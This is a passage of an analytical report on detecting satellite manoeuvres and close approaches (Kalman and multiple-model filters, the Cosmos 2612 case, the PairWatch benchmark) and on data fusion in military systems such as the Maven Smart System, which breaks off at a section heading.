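Manoeuvres are routine. Geostationary satellites fire their thrusters every week or two to hold position, and Starlink satellites made 49,384 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024, according to SpaceX figures cited by Mao and colleagues. Few operators announce manoeuvres in advance. According to *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026), operational catalogues mostly detect them by fitting one orbit to a batch of observations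 and checking for unusually large residuals. Such methods can find velocity changes of a few centimetres per second in geostationary orbit, but only after the next track arrives, hours or days later.

A person has to choose the threshold, and a threshold that suits one satellite and sensor may not suit another. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (Zhou, Armellin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison of confidence levels. The method starts with a region of possible orbits that should contain the true one with, for example, 90 percent confidence. It finds the orbit in that region that comes closest to the new observation, then converts the remaining misfit into a confidence level. If that level is above 90 percent, even the best-fitting orbit in the region is a poor match, and the method flags a manoeuvre. A second version repeats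 the comparison over a range of confidence levels, so nobody has to choose a single level.

In simulations of spacecraft between the Earth and the Moon, observed by direction only, the second version was right in up to 99.33 percent of cases, at least 10 percent better than the methods Zhou and colleagues compared it with. Manoeuvres are rare in real tracking data, so even with a method this accurate, most flags could be false.

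Long burns are harder to reconstruct than short ones. Chemical engines change a satellite's velocity in seconds or minutes, but electric thrusters push weakly for much longer. Mao and colleagues calculated the error from treating a long burn as instantaneous, for a thrust of one millimetre per second squared along the orbit. Over the following day, the error averaged 3.9 metres for a five-minute burn and 2.5 km for a 40-minute one. Their method therefore tries many combinations of start and end time, discards those that leave large residuals, and keeps the one that would have used the least fuel. They tested it on real manoeuvres by two European satellites, Sentinel-3A and Sentinel-6A. The method works poorly when the thrust is at right angles to the orbital plane, because burns of different lengths then have almost the same effect.

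### Cosmos 2612

On 17 October, Novelly (2026) reported in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* that a Russian satellite had come close to a US-owned commercial one, part of a network that has supported Ukraine's military. The Russian satellite was Cosmos 2612 and the other was ICEYE-X36, which carries an imaging radar. Buitrago Montenegro used public data to test statistically whether the two orbits could have converged naturally.

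His test takes the last TLEs from several days before the closest approach, projects both satellites' orbits forward as if neither had manoeuvred, and compares their predicted relative position with the actual one. It rejects natural drift as the explanation if the two differ by more than three times the error in the table above (adjusted for combining two satellites). None of 5,087 predictions from quiet periods had missed by that much.

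If both satellites had only drifted for the previous 3.2 days, they would have been about 345 km apart at the time of closest approach. They were less than a kilometre apart, a discrepancy of 46 times the expected error. Buitrago Montenegro then repeated the prediction, leaving out one satellite's manoeuvres at a time. Without those of Cosmos 2612, the prediction was off by 96 times its expected error, but without those of ICEYE-X36 it was off by only 0.14 times, which showed that Cosmos 2612, the Russian satellite, had done the manoeuvring.

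The TLEs also show the earlier steps. In May, Cosmos 2612 tilted its orbit by 0.9 degrees to match that of ICEYE-X36. This took a velocity change of 117 metres per second, about two-thirds of the total the approach required. On 30 September, Cosmos 2612 climbed to 47 km above its target. A higher orbit takes longer, so ICEYE-X36 gained a full lap on it every six and a half days, which let the Russian operators choose when to bring it back down. They lowered it between 10 and 12 October, to a position about 450 km behind ICEYE-X36. Cosmos 2612 then closed in and stayed within 5 km for 41 hours before withdrawing.

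The two spacecraft came closest on 18 October, when they were less than 0.79 km apart with 95 percent confidence. The calculated distance was 39 metres, but the data are far too coarse to support that figure. *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (Novelly, 2026) includes pictures of the two spacecraft by the imaging company Vantor, with an estimated distance of 1.02 km, which fits the reconstruction.

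Buitrago Montenegro changed two of his rules after seeing the first results. The original rule for deciding which satellite was responsible was inconclusive. It relied on a manoeuvre detector that had also flagged ICEYE-X36, at its usual noise rate. Changing rules afterwards normally weakens a test, but he discloses the change, and discrepancies this large would appear under any reasonable rules. He also knew in advance which two satellites to examine. Orbital data cannot show what the approach was for, or whether the owner of ICEYE-X36 had agreed to it.

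### Filters that run several motion models

A Kalman filter that assumes pure drift loses a satellite that manoeuvres. An interacting multiple model filter runs at least two versions side by side, including one that assumes drift and one that allows for a sudden change of velocity by making its predictions much less certain. After each observation, the filter raises the probability of the version that predicted it better.

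If the manoeuvre model starts with a probability of 3 percent, and a new observation is 20 times as likely under it as under the drift model, its odds rise from 3:97 to 60:97, a probability of 38 percent. A second observation like the first raises the probability to 93 percent. Han and colleagues declare a manoeuvre when the probability passes 50 percent.

The filter also needs a setting for how likely a drifting satellite is to start a manoeuvre at each step, which nobody knows for a foreign satellite. If the setting is too low, the filter misses small burns. If it is too high, the filter raises false alarms and tracks less accurately. Some designs use the filter's own output to adjust the setting during tracking, but Han and colleagues found a flaw in this method. At each step the filter blends the two models' estimates, which pulls the drift model towards the satellite's new path. The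 drift model's residuals then stay small after a burn, so they no longer show that the satellite has manoeuvred.

They added a filter that assumes drift and is never blended with the others. When its d² is normal, the chance of a manoeuvre starting stays near 0.5 percent per step, but it can rise to 60 percent after a surprising observation. To set the scale, they accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm from this filter over 371 observations, or about one in 7,400 per observation. The once-in-370 limit from the earlier example would have produced about one false alarm per run.

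Han and colleagues tested the design in a simulation in which four satellites in low orbit measured the direction of a geostationary satellite every minute for more than six hours. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each filter declared a manoeuvre, for a burn along the direction of flight. The single-model filter is in effect a statistical test, because it declares a manoeuvre when d² exceeds 30.

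| Percent of runs | No burn | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, fixed setting | 11 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 100 |
| Single drift model with a threshold | 2 | 2 | 56 | 98 | 100 |
| Han and colleagues' filter | 3 | 12 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

For burns of one metre per second, the new filter detected 80 percent, while the standard two-model filter detected burns no more often than it raised false alarms. When Han and colleagues controlled the setting with the blended drift model instead of the separate one, the new filter's detection rate fell to 2 percent, so the gain came from keeping the drift model separate.

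Detecting a burn of this size took a median of 107 minutes, against nine minutes for a burn of three metres per second. The simpler single-model filter also tracked a drifting satellite more accurately than the new filter, with a typical error of 0.45 km against 0.74 km, but its error was three times as large in the hour after a small burn. These results all assume an observation every minute, which a sensor network could provide only for a few satellites of special interest.

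### Learned classifiers

A program can learn from examples what a manoeuvre looks like, instead of calculating how large a residual should be. Zhou and colleagues describe several attempts, including image-style networks that search TLE histories and recurrent networks that read tracking data in sequence. They consider this work promising but immature, because there is little labelled data from real manoeuvres and the models' decisions are hard to interpret.

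Without labelled data, researchers can use anomaly detection. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects on up to five years of TLEs. Their preferred model, an autoencoder, compresses the six numbers that describe an orbit into five and then reconstructs the original six. Because it reconstructs unfamiliar orbits badly, they treat a large reconstruction error as an anomaly.

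The best autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.764 and an accuracy of 76 percent. An isolation forest, a much simpler method that counts the random cuts needed to separate a data point from the rest, had an F1 score of 0.758 and an accuracy of 81 percent. These scores don't measure how well either method finds manoeuvres, because Kurtenbach and colleagues had no record of real ones. They instead labelled a value as anomalous if it lay far outside the middle half of the values for that object, so a program that applied this rule would have had an F1 score of 1.0.

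They also report that anomalies were 176 percent more common in the six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine than in the six months before that. Every object was Russian, so there is no comparison with other countries' satellites over the same period. Many of the 2,544 objects were presumably dead satellites that cannot manoeuvre, because the selection excluded only debris and objects without recent TLEs. A change in the upper atmosphere or in the tracking network could have contributed to the rise.

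Physical methods are probably better than machine learning for deciding whether a single satellite has fired its engine, because they need no labelled examples and engineers can set their false-alarm rate in advance. Machine learning is more useful when the pattern is hard to express as a formula, such as the way one satellite moves around another over two weeks.

### PairWatch and the case for looking at pairs

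In 2019 and 2020 two Russian satellites, Cosmos 2542 and 2543, shadowed the US national-security satellite USA 245. According to earlier work that Buitrago Montenegro summarises, Cosmos 2542 occupied almost the same orbital plane as USA 245 and periodically came within tens of kilometres of it. Its individual burns would not have looked unusual by themselves and were significant only because of where USA 245 was.

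Kwon and Yoon (2026) argue in *PairWatch* that a detector should examine two satellites together. Their program, also called PairWatch, takes a pair and a 14-day window and calculates both positions every hour, giving 336 steps. At each step it can record four features: the distance between the satellites, how fast that distance is changing, their relative speed, and the angle between their orbital planes. Kwon and Yoon leave out the distance because harmless pairs can fly closer together than a satellite and its inspector, and an inspector can wait at a distance that looks harmless before it moves in.

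However, leaving out the distance may not remove it from the data, because relative speed can reflect it. As Buitrago Montenegro explains, two satellites that follow each other along one orbit have different velocities because they are moving in slightly different directions around the Earth. In low orbit this difference is about one metre per second for each kilometre of separation. If PairWatch calculates relative speed in the ordinary way, as its formula suggests, a pair 200 km apart has a relative speed of about 220 metres per second, compared with about one metre per second for a pair one kilometre apart. Relative speed was also the most useful feature. Removing it lowered PairWatch's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.79, whereas removing the angle between the planes made no real difference.

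PairWatch is an adaptation of the Anomaly Transformer, a network that reconstructs a series of measurements and, at each hour, gives more weight to some other hours than to the rest. The original starts from the assumption that hours close together in time are the most relevant. Kwon and Yoon add a second term:

weight(t, t′) ∝ exp( −(t − t′)² ÷ σ² − α × ‖g(t) − g(t′)‖² ÷ β² )

The first term gives more weight to hours close in time, and the second to hours when the relative motion, g, was similar, even if they are days apart. The network learns the two widths, σ and β, and the strength of the second term, α. Each feature enters g twice, once with its sign and once without, so an hour when the satellites were closing resembles an hour when they were separating at the same rate. This matches the pattern of an inspection, in which one satellite approaches, slows down and then leaves. The final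 score is the reconstruction error, with the most weight on hours where the learned weights agree with the formula.

### The benchmark and the scores

The benchmark has 359 windows. Only 11 contain documented approaches, all by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020. Another 100 contain simulated approaches, and 54 contain ordinary station-keeping. The rest contain harmless pairs that stay near each other in orbit, including neighbouring Starlink satellites, the GRACE-FO research satellites about 205 km apart, and the German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, which pass within 120 metres of each other. Kwon and Yoon reserved all the documented approaches for the test set of 186 windows.

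The table gives AUROC, the chance that a real or simulated approach scores higher than a harmless window. The second column counts only real approaches, and the third also leaves out the TanDEM-X windows.

| AUROC | All approaches | Real approaches | Real, without TanDEM-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on one satellite | 0.600 | 0.228 | 0.175 |
| Largest swing in closing rate | 0.529 | 0.380 | 0.286 |
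| One-class SVM on pair features | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.793 |
| LSTM-AD | 0.957 | 0.810 | 0.906 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.862 | 0.848 | 0.968 |
| TranAD | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| PairWatch | 0.885 | 0.874 | 1.000 |

The isolation forest, which analysed one satellite at a time, scored 0.228 on real approaches, far worse than guessing. It responds to manoeuvres by the target, but the real targets were passive, while many satellites in the harmless windows were manoeuvring to hold position. It therefore ranked the harmless windows above the real approaches more than three-quarters of the time.

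Operators' rule of thumb, which flags the largest swings in closing rate, failed for a related reason. An inspector satellite matches its target's orbit, so the distance between them changes more gently than in almost any harmless pair. Every real approach had a smaller swing than every station-keeping window. Reversing the rule would separate those two groups perfectly, but it would fail against Starlink neighbours, whose swings are just as small. Distinguishing approaches from station-keeping is therefore easy, and a new detector deserves credit mainly for its performance on the rest of the benchmark.

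With TanDEM-X excluded, PairWatch was the only method that could separate all 11 real approaches from the 82 remaining harmless windows with a single threshold. Its lowest-scoring approach was only 0.010 above its highest-scoring harmless window. TranAD missed full separation by 0.005, and its AUROC on real approaches was statistically indistinguishable from PairWatch's.

Kwon and Yoon present a resampling test as proof that the separation is not an accident of the small sample. They drew new samples from the 93 scores 1,000 times, and PairWatch separated the groups every time. This result was guaranteed, because samples drawn from two groups that do not overlap cannot overlap either. A binomial calculation gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Eleven successes in eleven are compatible with a true recall as low as 76 percent, and no false alarms in 82 windows are compatible with a false-alarm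 rate as high as 3.6 percent, which would matter a great deal across a whole catalogue. Even these limits assume that the windows are independent and that someone fixed the threshold before seeing the scores.

The real cases are also narrower than the word "adversarial" in the paper's title suggests. Kwon and Yoon define an adversary as the operator of a satellite that approaches one it does not own, but by their description, the 11 approaches were between Russian inspector satellites, such as Cosmos 2542 and Cosmos 2543, not between a Russian satellite and USA 245. The benchmark therefore contains no real approach to another country's satellite, though the motion in such an approach may be the same.

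### A simulator's fingerprint and a harmless formation

In the first column, LSTM-AD, a recurrent network that predicts each step from earlier ones, scored highest. Kwon and Yoon traced its seven-point lead to a single comparison, between simulated approaches and the TanDEM-X formation, where LSTM-AD scored 0.98 and the other three neural networks scored between 0.58 and 0.64. Without that comparison, LSTM-AD fell from first to last among the neural networks, at 0.949, and PairWatch rose to first, at 0.972.

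Kwon and Yoon's explanation is that LSTM-AD had learned to recognise simulated data. Simulated trajectories differ from real ones in small ways that have nothing to do with an approach, and a network can use those differences to tell the two groups apart. Real approaches lack those differences, and LSTM-AD scored only 0.60 at distinguishing them from TanDEM-X. It scored 0.82 at distinguishing them from ordinary station-keeping, whereas PairWatch and two other networks scored 1.00. This is shortcut learning, the same fault that let Shaya's radar network identify vehicles from the ground around them. Researchers have few real approaches to work with and will go on using simulated ones, so a network can easily get a high overall score by recognising simulated data. Kwon and Yoon recommend reporting a separate score for each source of positive and negative cases.

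PairWatch has a serious weakness of its own. When the task was to distinguish real approaches from TanDEM-X, a pair of German satellites, every neural network had an AUROC of about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The two satellites circle each other in a helix to make three-dimensional radar maps, so the distance between them shrinks and grows during every orbit. PairWatch's extra term amplifies this symmetrical pattern. An AUROC of 0.60 means that about 40 percent of the TanDEM-X windows outscore a typical real approach, so a threshold low enough to catch all 11 approaches would flag at least that share of the windows.

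Operators could put TanDEM-X on a list of known formations and ignore its alerts. This works for a pair with a known owner and a public purpose. Kwon and Yoon conclude that, at the precision of TLEs, such a formation differs from an inspection only in its purpose, which is not in the data.

They also tried PairWatch on one Chinese case, without retraining it. In January 2022 the satellite Shijian-21 approached and docked with a dead navigation satellite, BeiDou-2 G2, in geosynchronous orbit. PairWatch gave the approach a higher score than 89 percent of the test windows, every harmless window outside the TanDEM-X set, and eight of the 11 Russian approaches. LSTM-AD did not flag it. The result is encouraging because the Russian approaches all took place in low orbit, where relative motion is much faster, but it is only one case and both satellites were Chinese.

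The data limit all these methods. Kwon and Yoon assume that prediction errors stay manageable over 14 days. Buitrago Montenegro's measurements suggest that this holds only if the program keeps switching to newer TLEs, since a prediction from a single TLE can be wrong by more than 100 km by the end of the 14 days. The public catalogue also leaves out the orbits of some military satellites, and a pair detector cannot examine a pair if one orbit is missing.

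### Screening a billion pairs

PairWatch takes about five milliseconds per window. Kwon and Yoon estimate that it could compare 6,000 objects in low orbit with their ten nearest neighbours in about five minutes, but a separate method has to find those neighbours first. The full catalogue had nearly 45,000 objects when the research organisation RAND studied the problem, or about a billion possible pairs.

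In the RAND report *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Space Domain Awareness* (November 2024), Nacouzi, Jacques and colleagues describe two tools they built for the US Space Force. The tools support conjunction assessment, the prediction of close passes so that operators can avoid collisions. One screens pairs of objects to find those that need a detailed calculation, and the other predicts an object's future position and the uncertainty around it. Both address the amount of computation that prediction requires, and neither is designed to detect hostile behaviour.

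The tools use Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of values for each adjustable number, where an ordinary network has one fixed value. Running the network many times with different values from those ranges produces a spread of answers, and a wide spread is a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Nacouzi and colleagues found that these networks did better than ordinary ones and offered an acceptable trade-off against the traditional calculations.

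The team's leader, Li Ang Zhang, described that trade-off as "much, much faster, but a little less accurate" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools*. Zhang wanted the tools to screen cases first so that analysts and computers could focus on the most urgent ones. The Space Force's computers had been at capacity for at least ten years, and the tools were meant to help until ATLAS, the computers' delayed replacement, was ready. The team tested the tools on fairly old machines but could not try them on the classified system. RAND's companion volume of the same title adds that how such tools affect the mission as a whole has not been well understood.

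NASA has had less success using machine learning to assess collision risk. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* (Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, 2025) collects experiments in which the agency's collision-risk programme applied machine learning to its large archive of close approaches. The methods it tested did not show promise for assessing risk. This is compatible with RAND's finding, because RAND's screening tool only has to decide which pairs need a proper calculation, whereas a risk assessment informs the decision to move a satellite. A screening tool can tolerate many false alarms, because the detailed calculation will remove them, but a pair that it wrongly discards is not checked again. Zhang's proposal allows for this by keeping the full calculations running in the background.

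## Combining images, tracks and reports into one picture

A satellite image can show a vehicle but not its radio transmissions, and orbital data can show that two satellites met but not what either was carrying. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate. For Cosmos 2612, photographs of the two spacecraft supported the distance that Buitrago Montenegro had calculated from orbital data. Several weak reports can together provide strong evidence, but only if they rest on separate observations.

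### Signals, detections and conclusions

Engineers can merge the raw data before detection, the detections themselves, or the conclusions drawn separately from each source. Merging raw data keeps the most information. Suppose two telescopes photograph the same faint satellite, and in each picture its light is 2.5 times as strong as the typical noise. A detector that requires a ratio of 3 will usually miss it in each picture. If software adds the pictures, the signal doubles from 2.5 to 5, but the noise grows only from 1 to about 1.4 because random errors partly cancel. The ratio rises to about 3.5, so the detector will usually find the satellite. This method needs the full pictures, and the software has to align them almost perfectly.

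Merging detections needs far less data. Each sensor's software produces its own detections, and a fusion program matches those that belong to the same object. To take an example with invented but plausible accuracies, a telescope accurate to one arcsecond can locate a satellite 1,000 kilometres away to within about 5 metres across the line of sight, but it can't measure the distance. A radar might measure the distance to within 20 metres, but its sideways error could be 350 metres in either direction. Combining the two measurements narrows the satellite's position to a space about 5 metres wide and 20 metres deep. The sensors' clocks must also be synchronised, because a satellite in low orbit travels about 75 metres in a hundredth of a second.

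Agencies can also merge conclusions without sharing their raw data, which they often want to keep secret. For example, two agencies might each report a missile launcher at the same place. However, a label alone doesn't show how certain the source was. A tank that a detector scored at 0.51 looks the same on a map as one it scored at 0.99.

All fusion systems must clean up their data before combining it. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese military's newspaper, describes how the US Maven system aligns data in time and place, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. Each step can introduce errors. If one satellite photographs a lorry at 10:00 and another intercepts a lorry's radio at 10:20, the same lorry could have driven ten kilometres in between at 30 kilometres an hour. A program that allows for too little movement will count one lorry as two, while one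 that allows for too much may merge two lorries into one.

### Using one sensor to aim another

Operators often use a report from one sensor to decide where to point another, which they call cueing. Suppose signals satellites locate a ship's radar exactly, and an imaging satellite whose pictures each cover six kilometres by six passes over ten minutes later. A ship with a top speed of 20 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 120 square kilometres, which would take three to four pictures to cover. After an hour the area would be 4,300 square kilometres, or about 120 pictures, so a cue that took an hour to arrive would have lost most of its value.

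Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, describes a case from the Transporter-10 launch. Intrack Radar Technologies predicted the rocket's path without having the launch data. When the payloads crossed into the southern hemisphere, Intrack cued another company, LeoLabs, to track them. The team had lost the payloads, but with LeoLabs' help it found them again within a few hours and worked out an orbit.

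A cue also directs the second sensor to more promising cases than a random search would. But if the analyst reading the second image knows what the first sensor reported, that knowledge may influence the reading and make the two reports less independent.

### A second report and a copy of the first

The missile-launcher example shows how much depends on the sources being independent. Of 10,000 vehicles, 1 percent were launchers. A sensor with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate flagged 90 launchers and 495 harmless vehicles, so about 15 percent of the vehicles it flagged were launchers.

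A second, equally accurate sensor then scans those 585 vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it flags 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 harmless vehicles. About 77 percent of the 106 vehicles flagged by both sensors are launchers.

Suppose instead that the second report comes from a program that passes on the first sensor's results. It flags all 585 vehicles again, and the probability stays at 15 percent. An analyst who mistakes the copy for an independent report will estimate it at 77 percent. Another copy would raise the analyst's estimate to 98 percent, although the true probability would still be 15 percent.

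In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the second report multiplies the odds by this ratio:

chance of a second flag if the vehicle is a launcher ÷ chance of a second flag if it is harmless

Both chances must be calculated given that the first sensor has already flagged the vehicle. For an independent sensor, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. For a copy, it is 1 ÷ 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Real sources can fall between these extremes. Suppose a certain share of second reports are copies, the rest are independent, and the analyst cannot tell which is which.

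| Share of second reports that are copies | Probability of a launcher after two flags |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% |
| All | 15% |

Even if only one report in ten is a copy, the probability falls from 77 to 53 percent, because a copy repeats every false alarm, while an independent sensor would reject 19 out of 20.

If a second sensor examines a flagged vehicle and does not flag it, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher falls from 15 to about 2 percent. Software that stores only positive detections loses this evidence and leaves the vehicle on the map at 15 percent.

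Two sources can make the same error even if neither copied the other. An inflatable decoy may fool two optical satellites, and two detectors trained on the same images may share a shortcut like the one Shaya found. Combining different kinds of sensor helps, because a decoy that looks right in visible light may look wrong on radar or give off too little heat.

### How shared databases disguise copies

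Suppose an analyst records a compound in a database as a barracks. Ten years later, another analyst uses that entry to label the compound in a new image, and a colleague cites the label in a report. A fusion platform then imports all three. Its map now lists three sources for "barracks", but they all go back to the first entry, and nobody has checked whether soldiers still live there. According to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026), an outdated record played a part in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which occupied a building previously used as a military complex.

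Tracking software can make the same mistake with numbers. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the satellite's estimated position had a standard deviation of 0.48 km. Suppose a partner network receives this estimate, stores it under its own name and sends it back. A program that treats the two estimates as independent will average them and report a standard deviation of 0.34 km, although no sensor has made a new observation.

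Engineers can prevent this by attaching to each estimate a list of the observations behind it, so that the software counts each observation once. Without that list, they can use a rule called covariance intersection, which avoids understating the uncertainty however many observations the two estimates share. For a single measured quantity, the rule keeps the more accurate estimate and ignores the other, even when the two are independent and combining them would be more accurate.

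### What Maven merges and what its users see

The US military does much of its fusion in the Maven Smart System. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics data and supply chain status. The number of sources does not show how many independent observations Maven has, because an image, the detections from it and a report that cites them can arrive through three different feeds.

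Users see a map on which they can switch between types of sensor. Detectors, including those that NGA manages, search images and video and mark anything they find with a yellow box. A person can then confirm or correct the label. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that what each user can see depends on their role and security clearance.

Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, roughly estimated in an interview that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it.

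### From a yellow box to a proposed strike

In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images for targets and proposed a decommissioned tank. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that soldiers confirmed the choice and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

In public demonstrations of the current system, a user selects a yellow box, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface. In the exercises Probasco studied, soldiers also had to narrow the list of targets to lawful ones, rank them by priority and send each request up the chain of command for approval.

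The detector contributes only to the early steps. A box around a building cannot show who is inside, so judging whether the target is lawful depends on other records. According to CSIS, Maven brings information about civilian populations into the interface, but that information is useful only if someone keeps it up to date.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the process used to require eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Copying data by hand is slow and causes mistakes, which Maven should reduce. But each transfer gave another person a chance to ask where a label had come from. On a single platform, a wrong label can go from detection to proposed strike without anyone retyping it, so the person who first confirms a label needs enough time and information to check it.

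### Language models in Maven

Maven also includes large language models, which let users ask questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible responses. CSIS describes tools that analyse uploaded documents, provide interactive assistants and help officials decide what intelligence they may share with allies. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the figures measure only speed.

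Maven originally used Anthropic's model, Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

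By then Maven had already changed models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that month that Maven's work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Users' preferences and the models' speed don't show which model makes fewer mistakes when summarising intelligence.

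Summaries can make copied reports harder to recognise. If three reports repeat one old database entry, a model might write that three sources identify a site as a barracks. The count would be correct, but the reader would overestimate the evidence. A summary that links each statement to the original observation would let an analyst see that all three reports rely on the same entry.

### From one army corps to 100,000 users

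The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then helped turn the technology into the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 companies took part, and developers delivered and tested changes in 90-day cycles. Soldiers noticed, for instance, that a detection algorithm became less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

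In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five major commands and on the Joint Staff (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion the following year. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, gave the last two figures (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October the Marine Corps offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers.

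In a March 2026 memo, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. He also moved oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts urged the renamed office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had done.

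Stanley said in September that the military now used Maven for logistics, force readiness and budgeting data as well as intelligence and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). This could improve a commander's picture of fuel and ammunition, but it also means that more people add data which others may later treat as an independent source.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

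Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The brief gives no performance measure for the claim, so it is unclear whether the corps matched the Iraq cell's speed, number of targets or accuracy. One corps commander had judged progress by targeting efficiency, which suggests speed or volume. The corps achieved the result in exercises ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so a wrong choice would have harmed no one.

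Two later publications make the claim look better supported than it is, because both rely on Probasco's report. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also cites Probasco for it, but adds that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100, whereas Probasco compared staff numbers.

Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a classified study with a more modest result. It found that planning an operation as large as the Iraq war took a tenth as many staff with Maven as without it, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an Economist article. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because planning a whole operation is a different task from running a targeting cell.

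Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to confirm an obvious tank in an open field, but it is hardly enough to trace three reports about a building to their sources.

### The Space Force's lab for commercial tools

The Space Force develops fusion tools for orbit at its Space Domain Awareness Tools, Applications and Processing Lab (TAP Lab) in Colorado Springs. The lab took in its first companies in late 2023. Its staff and military operators break down the sequence of steps in an attack on US forces, then publish problems for industry to solve. Kratos, a company that works on satellite ground systems, quotes two of them. The first is to write software that detects the start of a space launch cycle in commercial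 or public images. The second is to automatically detect "proximity events between satellite pairs", which is close to what PairWatch does.

Companies work on the problems together in three-month rounds. They must meet minimum criteria but don't compete for a place. Erwin (2026) reported in *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* that more than 400 companies had taken part in two years and that the lab's website listed 61 problems. According to Space Systems Command, participants in four of the rounds developed Welder's Arc, a prototype threat-warning system made entirely from commercial components by several vendors.

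To get prototypes into the systems operators use, the Space Force moved the lab under Kronos, its programme for software that merges data in real time and supports planning for operations in orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from Lab to Operations Faster* lists the National Space Defense Center and the multinational Combined Space Operations Center among the users. The Space Force has also asked industry for AI decision-support tools and a "space attack planning toolkit" for Kronos.

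The Space Force paid companies almost $124 million for space data and services from 2023 to 2025, according to a government audit described in *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026). In October 2026 it chose six companies, which all track objects in orbit, for its commercial reserve (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*).

How much a company adds to the picture depends on where its data comes from. A firm with its own radar or telescope can supply a new observation, while one that analyses the public catalogue may offer better software but bases its alerts on the same TLEs as everyone else. If three firms using the catalogue report an approach between two satellites, one wrong TLE could explain all three alerts. Commercial data has also met resistance inside the military. Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains*,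 written when the lab was new, mentions concerns about reliability and fears that companies might reveal secret US satellites.

### Systems elsewhere

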